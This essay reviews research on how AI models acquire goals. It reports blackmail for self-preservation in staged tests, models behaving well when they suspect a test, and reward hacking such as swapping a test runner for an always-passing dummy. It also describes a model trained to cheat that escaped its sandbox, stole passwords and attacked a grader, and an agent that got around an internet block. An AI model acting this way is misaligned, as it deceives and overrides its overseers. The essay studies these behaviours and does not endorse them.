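The judges were influencing the training of other models. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report a model that considered how its actions might change itself or its successors. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and found this in records of routine tests of GLM-5.3, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Occasionally the model reasoned that its output might become training data, so misbehaving now could make future misbehaviour more likely. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models.

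They call this *update-aware reasoning*. A model with bad goals could use it to avoid correction by behaving well during training, then pursue those goals once people were using it. GLM-5.3's reasoning was more benign, since it seemed to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting, but the same reasoning would work equally well for goals they didn't want.

In *Misaligned!*, the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo as finding this reasoning in only one or two runs per thousand. He also finds it unsurprising that a model that knows enough about training would think about its effects. That seems right, and it limits what the finding shows about desire, since a model can know that its actions will shape its successors without wanting to shape them. The reasoning becomes evidence of a desire when it changes what the model does, and Højmark and Newman say that GLM-5.3 did sometimes take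 such thoughts into account when deciding how to act.

Højmark and Newman guess that the habit came from reinforcement learning, during which the model learned to think at length about how its work would be graded. They want outside evaluators to look for it during training, because a model that used this reasoning to hide its goals might already have preserved them by the time training ends.

### Does the model know that it is a test?

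A model can also behave well because it suspects it is in a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and the simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions it. That misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, so Lynch and colleagues also cite an experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations. The model never blackmailed Kyle in the original scenario, but it blackmailed him about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its representations of being in a test.

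This is better evidence than the earlier comparison between runs that Claude Opus 4 classified as real and runs it classified as a test, because here the researchers directly changed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. A perfect test score can therefore overstate how well a model would behave elsewhere. But even with the suspicion suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 refrained about 93% of the time, in a scenario where Opus 4 had refrained in 4% of runs. Unless much of the suspicion remained, it doesn't explain most of the improvement.

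Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often sabotaged the experiment, mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It still hid its interference in 7 of those 12, and did so in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made any difference.

OpenAI describes one way that suspicion of being tested could cause bad behaviour. A model may recognise a safety test but wrongly guess what the test rewards. If it decides that the examiners want obedience, it may follow a dangerous instruction it was supposed to refuse. Late in one course of reinforcement learning, OpenAI found that models' reasoning about tests and graders had become so elaborate that in some scenarios it was hard to tell whether a model thought it was in a safety test.

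## How do training text and rewards give an AI its goals?

Training produced an OpenAI model that was preoccupied with its graders and an Anthropic model that would blackmail an executive, though neither company intended this. A model can pick up unintended goals from the text it learns to predict and from the rewards that shape it afterwards. Other agents can also change what it does after training.

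### Predicting a character

A language model that has only been pretrained has no personality of its own, but it is very good at inferring who is writing. For Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a journalist gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, 143 words of an article that was newer than the model, and it correctly named the author.

Even after later training has taught a model to act as an assistant, a prompt can bring out another character. In February 2024, a Reddit user found that Microsoft's Copilot acted like a tyrant if someone complained about its new name, "SupremacyAGI", and about being legally required to worship it. It told one user to kneel and threatened disobedient people with torture and death. The complaint set up a familiar story about a tyrannical AI, and Copilot responded as the tyrant. Microsoft blocked the prompt within days.

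Human writing is full of explorers, swindlers and murderers, so an AI could learn from pretraining to play a character that wants knowledge, control over people or violence for its own sake. But those desires may disappear when the AI stops playing the character, as SupremacyAGI's desires did when the conversation ended.

### Why Claude blackmailed Kyle

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail in Anthropic's staged tests:

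- Anthropic's training in good conduct had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
- Training for other abilities, such as coding, had taught the model something that carried over badly.
- Safety training had left gaps, which the model filled with habits from pretraining.

They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of conversations with users in which it had no tools, but in the blackmail test it acted on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think it took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

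In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". An AI that sabotaged the research only because it had worked out that this would serve its goal should do so equally often under any name. The result makes more sense if safety training had linked good conduct to a character called Claude, and the model was now playing someone else. Training had linked them only weakly, though, since the model still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

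Kutasov and colleagues also took a model straight from pretraining and trained it on 14 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of invented stories about AIs that behaved well. They then gave it some ordinary training in conversation. It misbehaved much less than a model trained without the stories, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

This is good evidence that text about AIs can change how a model acts, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the original blackmail, because a remedy can work even if it doesn't address the cause. Testing that directly would require pretraining a model without the stories about evil AIs.

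The case against the other two explanations also has a gap. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misbehaviour fell during further reinforcement learning, when it should have risen if rewards were to blame. But they ran this test on a small model, using only tasks designed to make it less harmful, so the result is little evidence about whether training for coding or other skills had contributed. The Next Web seems about right in calling the story explanation plausible and doubting that anyone can yet say whether it is complete.

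### Good answers and good reasons

Training a model on examples of what it should have done helped surprisingly little in one experiment. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal could advance it by doing something unethical. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 answers in which the AI resisted. They then produced new answers by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be honest and to leave important decisions to people, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI in these answers made the same choices but put more effort into explaining why they were right.

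A third set of examples put the dilemma in someone else's hands. A user asked for advice, and the model only had to give it. In one conversation, an engineer protecting a power grid from hackers asked how far automatic defences should be able to act without human approval. The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

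| Examples used in training | Amount of text | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas that closely resembled the tests. Much of the advice's effect came from a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

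The model's explanations changed too. In a typical answer before this training, the model described blackmail as an ethical grey area and went ahead with it, because shutdown would stop it from serving American interests. In one answer afterwards, it considered five options and chose to accept the shutdown, which the company had properly approved. It wrote that people should shut down an AI that is willing to blackmail people to survive.

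The researchers also taught the constitution through documents such as invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. In one set of experiments, these documents and stories about admirable AIs together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether showing good mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

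These results fit the idea that a model learns what sort of character it is and then acts accordingly. A character with reasons for refusing blackmail can also refuse things nobody thought to list, which a rule against blackmail wouldn't cover. But the model hadn't fully taken on the character. After the training, it still gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what it believed itself, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

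Training on dilemmas close to a test can also hide a fault without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. A high score is weak evidence of good character for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the only released models that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, but it is stronger evidence for the later models.

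### The wrong lesson from a good reward

Reinforcement learning sometimes goes wrong because the reward is poorly designed. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a score that measures exactly the right thing. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In an older experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, which required keys. When they later put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. During training, an agent that pursued keys for their own sake would have scored about as well as one that pursued them only to open chests, so the reward did little to favour one over the other. Collecting keys should have been an instrumental goal, but it had become something like a final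 one. Another agent learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where they were abundant, then cut down all the trees in places where they were not.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a violent version of this problem, in which an AI with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can test its drugs. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, it refused and said it would aim to save lives without causing needless harm. He argues that such mistakes become rarer and smaller as systems learn from a wider range of situations. Any current language model can explain why it would be foolish to hoard keys and ignore the chests, and none of the known examples involves an error nearly large enough to cause a catastrophe.

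Experience has shown that he was right about the simple mistakes. But a model can explain why something is wrong and still do it. Several models called blackmail unethical and then sent the threat. Training on a wider range of tasks also corrects a mistaken goal only if one of those tasks reveals the mistake. A model that wants a high score will do what its developers intend whenever the score measures what they intend. Developers can't use the reward to distinguish it from a model that shares their aims, however many such tasks they add.

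### How a habit spreads

In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times and the training compares each attempt's score with the average. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much a habit then gains from each batch of attempts:

gain = constant × share of attempts that show the habit × their average advantage

The gain is added to the logarithm of the habit's weight, so equal gains multiply the weight by equal factors. Suppose that a model checks its work in 40% of its attempts, and that these score 0.1 above average. It cheats in only 1% of attempts, but these score 2 above average. With the constant set to 1, checking gains 0.04 and cheating gains 0.02, so checking grows faster at first. A habit that never appears can't grow, so pretraining has a lasting influence by largely determining which habits the model starts with.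 The report found that a habit's starting frequency and its advantage together predicted the effects of training better than its frequency alone.

A habit can even spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple simulated learner that had 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on an action's quality. Actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. That trait became more common during training, while traits correlated with poor quality became rarer. Similarly, if agents that refuse to give up solve more problems and also tend to ignore restrictions, training could make ignoring restrictions more common even though no grader rewarded it.

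Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as trying to work out what the grader will reward.

For example, suppose a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, which the model uses in 10% of attempts at that task. In 1% of attempts at every task, the model instead works out what the grader will reward. Either approach raises its score by 1. Each trick then gains 0.1 per batch of its own task, but only one batch in a hundred is of that task, so it gains 0.001 per batch on average. Thinking about the grader gains 0.01 in every batch, ten times as much. With only one kind of task,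 the trick would gain ten times as much as thinking about the grader.

This assumes that a habit learned in one task carries over fully to the others, which real habits often don't. *Physics of RL* uses a more careful toy model and similarly finds that, with enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare. So the breadth that Thorstad relies on may get rid of narrow mistakes, such as hoarding keys, while encouraging the much more general mistake of seeking reward.

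### Whose side does the model take?

*Reward-seeking* means aiming at whatever the grader scores highly instead of at what the developer or user wants. It is hard to detect because graders usually give high scores to what the developer or user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims by changing what a model believed. They wrote thousands of false documents, including style guides and transcripts of meetings. In the documents for one copy of the model, OpenAI's graders preferred double quotation marks in computer code and its leaders preferred single ones. In the documents for another copy, these preferences were reversed. If each copy tended to use the marks it thought the graders preferred, the model was following the graders' preferences over the leaders'.

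The documents described only what people and graders preferred, never how AIs behaved, so the model had no example to imitate. The disagreement between the grader and the leaders also mattered, because in early trials that mentioned only one party's preference, models sometimes assumed that the others would want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, its preferences changed comparatively little.

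Quotation marks are harmless, so they also tried honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

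The late model was the more honest of the two when it expected honesty to be rewarded. A developer who tested it under those conditions would conclude that training had improved its character, when training had mainly made its honesty depend on the grader. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could benefit from falsifying reports to a regulator.

These were not the models that OpenAI released, and the trend was weaker in some coding tests than in others. The trend may also not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

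A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or only to avoid being retrained so that it can pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues can't tell these motives apart, since either would lead the model to do what it thought the grader wanted. The difference would matter a great deal if people lost the ability to retrain the model. A model that sought approval only to avoid retraining would no longer need it, but one that wanted it for its own sake might keep seeking it, possibly by taking over whatever produces the score.

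Either kind would have reason to manipulate people whenever a person grades it, much as the small models trained on users' approval learned to flatter and lie. Neither would have any particular interest in violence, but if the grader seemed to want it, they would have no reason to avoid it.

### From cheating to wider misconduct

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Cheating on a coding test does little harm, so the worry is what else a model learns from it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a strange result from 2025 that made this worry more serious. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model became nasty in general. It advised a bored user to try expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as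 its favourite historical figure.

Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. One explanation is that the model treats its training as evidence of what sort of character it is playing, and people who plant security flaws tend to be bad people. This fits a related experiment, in which a model that learned to use nineteenth-century names for birds also began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women. It would also explain why a model could write insecure code for a cybersecurity class without becoming malicious, since a decent person might do that too.

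Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. Attempts to repeat this elsewhere have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that openly available models reliably learned to cheat, but only some went on to wider misconduct, and not consistently.

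In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat caused almost no broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding tasks where cheating was possible. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. It also learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, which let it pass tests the researchers had thought secure. But neither model became more likely to sabotage work, help malicious people or express cruel opinions, even when trained to cheat despite an explicit and very stern prohibition.

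The models were capable of becoming broadly misaligned, because both did when the researchers trained them on insecure code. A better explanation may be that the Anthropic and UK experiments first trained models on documents about reward hacking, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov let theirs discover it. The documents may have taught the models to treat cheating as a single trait, typical of a bad character. Models that discover tricks separately may just learn those tricks, without linking them to a character. Yudelson and Ivanov also admit that they may not have trained their models for long enough.

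In unfamiliar settings, the models also seldom searched for the best-rewarded action, though they took it if they happened to find it. They often stopped after the first trick they tried. So a reward for results can teach a model to use an opportunity without teaching it to search for one.

### The model that behaved until someone graded it

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a much more capable model, which they call Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew could be cheated. In simulations, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. In a replica of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it also tried to take over the grader. It gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version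 from before the model began cheating never made an unauthorised attack.

This looks like the ruthless pursuit of a goal, and it is fairly good evidence of a desire as defined in the first section, since the model kept looking for ways around obstacles to a high score. But the desire was narrow. Hacker-Opus appeared to behave as well as an ordinary model where there was no obvious grader and nothing to gain by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign of a desire to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond its current task.

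Astral Codex Ten finds it puzzling and slightly reassuring that training on insecure code corrupted one model's whole character, while the model that learned to cheat kept its ethics mostly intact outside graded tasks. The essay discusses a suggestion by the blogger Nostalgebraist that models carry reflexes, such as an irritating writing style, from graded tasks into ordinary ones, but not elaborate scheming. A model may also treat cheating on a test as part of getting through training rather than as a sign of its character.

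How reassuring this is depends on how well the boundary between graded tasks and other work holds. Anthropic could get Hacker-Opus to do things it normally refused by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Much ordinary work is also scored. An agent that runs a shop and knows its owner will judge it by monthly sales is in a situation much like a graded task, and it may have opportunities to deceive customers and sabotage rivals. Qi and colleagues also found that it was very hard to tell from the usual behavioural tests that anything was wrong with the model.

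Good behaviour can apparently generalise too, just as training on bad code can give a model a bad character. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training that used only health-related conversations also improved its behaviour on other subjects. However, Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their stories and documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks reward cheating.

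### Learning from other agents

An agent can also pick up bad behaviour after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems. One test for each problem was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a dishonest one could break its instructions by writing code that passed the faulty test.

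Agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. The cause was a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

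When agents saw in the record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated too. An AI reviewer later rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid suggests two explanations, and both are probably partly right. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why one sentence about it could start the cheating. They can also learn a method from the record. Honest code always failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat taught them something they could use.

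Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from a single agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round, and the record didn't show whether the system had accepted its work. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when honest agents kept quiet, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheating agent's work. In those teams, 82% of agents cheated even after an honest teammate had warned them.

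The model mattered as well as the company. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Claude models aren't always harder to corrupt.

These agents' weights stayed the same throughout, so none of them learned anything permanently. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and were still in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

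Being among other agents therefore seems more likely to change what an agent thinks it may do than to give it lasting desires. Vaid tested only cheating on code, which is far from violence. An agent that would never hurt anyone when working alone might do so after seeing a group's system accept such harm, but no experiment here shows that. Manipulation is more plausible, because an agent that sells things could easily see a colleague's misleading pitch next to a record of the sale. If developers then trained the next model on the group's successful work, a habit that would have ended with the conversation could become permanent.

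## Can a peaceful AI be expected without deliberate design?

*Deliberate design* here means anything people do to stop an AI from harming or manipulating others, such as training it in good conduct, testing it before release, limiting what it can access, or passing laws that make its developer pay for damage. Developers train every AI model for some purpose, but a company that trains one to write code may not consider whether it could hurt anyone. Similarly, if breeders select dogs only for small size and small dogs happen to be gentle, the gentleness comes by default, whereas breeding dogs to be gentle is deliberate design.

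Recent models' good behaviour in tests can't show whether an AI would be peaceful without deliberate design, because companies worked hard to produce that behaviour. People who expect peace by default usually give one of four reasons: AI never evolved an urge to dominate, intelligence brings moral insight, AI learns human decency from human writing, or harmful products fail in the market.

### An urge that machines never evolved

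The fear that a highly intelligent machine would want to rule may come from our own ancestry. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another and so have more offspring, which makes it easy for us to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals. Our goals of survival and dominance came from evolution, which AI systems never went through.

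Elephants seem to support the view that the urge to dominate doesn't come from intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, so something else must explain the difference. Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. The psychologist Steven Pinker also traces the urge to dominate to evolution rather than intelligence. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he calls subjugation by AI a more dubious danger than climate change or nuclear war.

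This is a good reason not to expect an AI to want power for its own sake, but it could still seek power as a means to something else. In a public exchange with LeCun and Zador that year, Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1, and there is a 1% chance that a bystander will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee. If the robot can press a button that disables the bystander, pressing it raises the average reward from 0.99 to 1. The robot will press it, without hatred or any instinct for survival, unless doing so reduces its reward by at least 0.01.

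LeCun replied that designers would have to be unbelievably stupid to leave out such safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. He may be right that safeguards are easy to add, but adding them is still deliberate design. He and Russell agree that an AI needs such design but disagree about how hard it is. Russell cited Facebook, which had built its system to maximise clicks, as evidence that people do leave out safeguards. LeCun pointed out that the company had since changed that goal. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, worried that as systems become more powerful, such mistakes will do more damage and leave less time to correct them.

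Zador objected that killing people is a risky way for a robot to fetch coffee, since the survivors might retaliate. He added that a robot too strong to be harmed by retaliation could just as well put an impenetrable shield around its off switch. Russell answered that we also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Still, a robot with such a shield would not need to kill anyone to stay on, so Zador's point gives some reason to think that an AI could escape control without violence.

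In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that AI systems have goals in the relevant sense. He argues that animals have lasting drives tied to a sense of self, while an AI has narrow targets that depend on context and does nothing until someone asks it to. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he adds that engineers have been making chess computers more capable for decades without making them harder to control.

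A chess computer considers only moves on a board, so it never considers being switched off, whereas an agent that handles a company's email can read about its own replacement. Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that have one. The chess comparison is therefore least useful for such systems, which are the ones people worry about most.

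### Would a wiser machine be a kinder one?

Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't supply a desire to dominate. If they are right, it presumably doesn't supply kindness either. Anyone who expects a very intelligent AI to be good because of its intelligence has to think that morality is an exception, because a mind can discover it by thinking and the discovery then changes what the mind wants.

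Take an AI that wants titanium cubes and could make more of them by flooding an inhabited valley. Moral insight would stop it only if all of these were true:

- There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. Philosophers call this view *moral realism*.
- A sufficiently intelligent AI would discover them.
- They forbid flooding the valley. They might instead require the AI to replace people with beings that suffer less.
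- Recognising that the flood is wrong would give the AI some desire not to cause it.
- That desire would outweigh its desire for cubes.

If each of these had an 80% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance of all five would be about 33%. The 80% is only an illustration, and anyone who accepts Hume's account of desire would say that recognising a wrong has almost no chance of leading to a desire to avoid it. On that account, "the flood is wrong" is a belief about the world, like "the valley is deep", and it motivates only an agent that already wants to avoid doing wrong.

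The same step conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which implies that an AI could still want cubes no matter how much it understood. Followers of Immanuel Kant reject Hume's account and think that reason alone can motivate an agent. But they would still need to show that skill at planning, which is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence, comes with that kind of reason.

Other philosophers, called internalists, hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive not to do it. But they often conclude that someone who calls murder wrong and feels no reluctance to commit it isn't really making a moral judgement and only knows what other people call wrong. An AI could likewise predict human moral opinions perfectly without making moral judgements or feeling any reluctance to do what people call wrong.

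Understanding people's pain well wouldn't necessarily make a clever AI care about it. Torturers, for example, use their understanding of pain to hurt people. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a mind that might want 200 strange things, such as its own kind of symmetry and code that uses little memory, and that adds them up into a score for each plan. A better understanding of pain would help this mind predict what people will do, but it wouldn't lower the score of a plan that hurts them unless one of the 200 things had to do with pain.

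Moral insight could change the behavior of an AI that already wanted to do right but was unsure what that involved. Such an AI would welcome a good argument against flooding the valley. But its desire to do right would need a source, and human writing is an obvious candidate.

### Does human writing pass on human decency?

Older arguments about dangerous AI often assumed that people would have to state its goal in a simple formula, as in Russell's example of an AI that is asked to cure cancer and starts by giving everyone tumours. Thorstad sees no reason to assume that advanced systems would need to be given goals so crudely. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal. A model trained on many accounts of illness can infer that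 people who ask for a cure don't want tumours, so nobody has to write down that exception.

An AI that has learned what people want from human writing is a real advance on the coffee robot. This learning happens partly by default, because companies would train models on human writing even if they cared only about profit. It makes a disaster caused by misunderstanding much less likely, but it doesn't give the model a motive to be good. A con man has to understand trust to exploit it, and several models in Anthropic's tests described blackmail as unethical in their output before going ahead with it.

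Thorstad's example of GPT-4o refusing to give people tumours is weak evidence about the effect of training on human writing alone, because OpenAI had already trained that model to refuse harmful requests. A model that had only been pretrained would be a fairer test, but such a model has no settled character.

Human writing also contains much cruelty. Boudry says that language models learn from people with all their failings, so they naturally produce deceptive text where deception makes sense. He finds this reassuring because it means the model isn't deceiving anyone for selfish reasons. But it is also a reason to doubt that models will be decent by default. A model that behaves as its situation suggests will be peaceful only when the situation suggests peaceful behaviour, and an agent that runs one side of a bitter lawsuit or a border dispute will have been trained on many accounts of ruthless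 behaviour in similar circumstances.

Even an AI that faithfully copied ordinary people might not be safe if it had great power. Carlsmith argues that people's restraint depends a lot on laws and on living among others with similar power. Many absolute rulers, who had few such checks, abused their power.

Still, human writing gives a model many examples of kindness before developers try to make it kind. If they want it to have a decent character, they can strengthen one it has already learned to imitate instead of building one from nothing. That may be why a fairly small amount of training in giving good advice changed Claude so much.

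### Would the market breed tame machines?

An AI that attacked its customers would be hard to sell, so companies have a selfish reason to make AI peaceful. Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domestic animals. People decide which systems to develop, release and copy, so systems that show signs of deceit or a desire to dominate should become less common, much as farmers avoid breeding from a bull that gores people.

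Competition has helped make dangerous technologies such as air travel and nuclear power safer, but so has regulation, which is deliberate design. Airlines compete on safety because passengers insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the costly legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer even though critics had predicted that competing companies would cut corners. Airline passengers, however, have an unusually strong interest in safety because their own lives are at risk. Customers have less reason to reject an AI that benefits them by harming someone else, for example by misleading their investors, and they may even prefer one that manipulates them with flattery.

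Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to favour selfish AI systems. His argument rests on two claims, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *In Darwinian twist, AI could go 'Terminator'* (2023), that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, some variants survive and spread better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. AI meets these conditions because models differ, companies copy the successful ones, and new models keep many features of old ones. Competing companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents, which Hendrycks expects to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds that the same rivalry could push companies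 to put profit before safety and hand over control to AI.

Suppose that 1% of agents cut corners. They get more done, so in each generation people make 10% more copies of them than of honest agents. After 49 generations, most agents cut corners. Suppose instead that customers catch and discard some of the corner-cutting agents in each generation. If they catch 10%, corner-cutting becomes rarer, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. If they catch only 5%, most agents still end up cutting corners, but it takes 105 generations, because 1.1 × 0.95 is only slightly more than 1. So the market could favor either kind of agent, depending on how much cutting corners increases copying and how often customers catch it.

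Boudry and Friederich have a good reply to the claim that any competition will breed selfishness. They argue that selfishness is typical of blind selection, whereas engineers can look ahead and remove a trait they dislike. But they also warn that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who study evolution and AI, think that even controlled breeding could go wrong. According to Boudry, they argued in an earlier paper that farmers select animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, while companies select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control animals. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes it hard to rule out rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry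 answers that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

But a selfish AI, unlike a dog, could work out what people are selecting for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich accept this, but they say the argument risks being circular because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. The argument isn't circular if selfishness can also arise in other ways, and ordinary training can produce a model that mainly wants a high score. Such a model would have a reason to look tame.

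### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

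OpenAI competes with Anthropic for software developers' business, and it announced this decision one day before its annual developer conference. The decision therefore counts against a simple version of Hendrycks's argument, in which rivalry forces companies to release whatever gets the most done.

This case is much weaker evidence that an AI would be peaceful without deliberate design. OpenAI's own researchers found the faults before the model was released, and so before customers could reject it, by testing whether it did what people wanted. Without that deliberate effort, OpenAI would probably have started selling a less honest model within weeks.

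Customer demand may also have made the problem worse. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when the work gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, an improvement customers would pay for. An agent that persists through obstacles is more useful, but it may also break rules that block its task.

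A company's standards for release also don't necessarily apply to the models it uses itself. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain as saying that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Yet many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around a block on internet access and used a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

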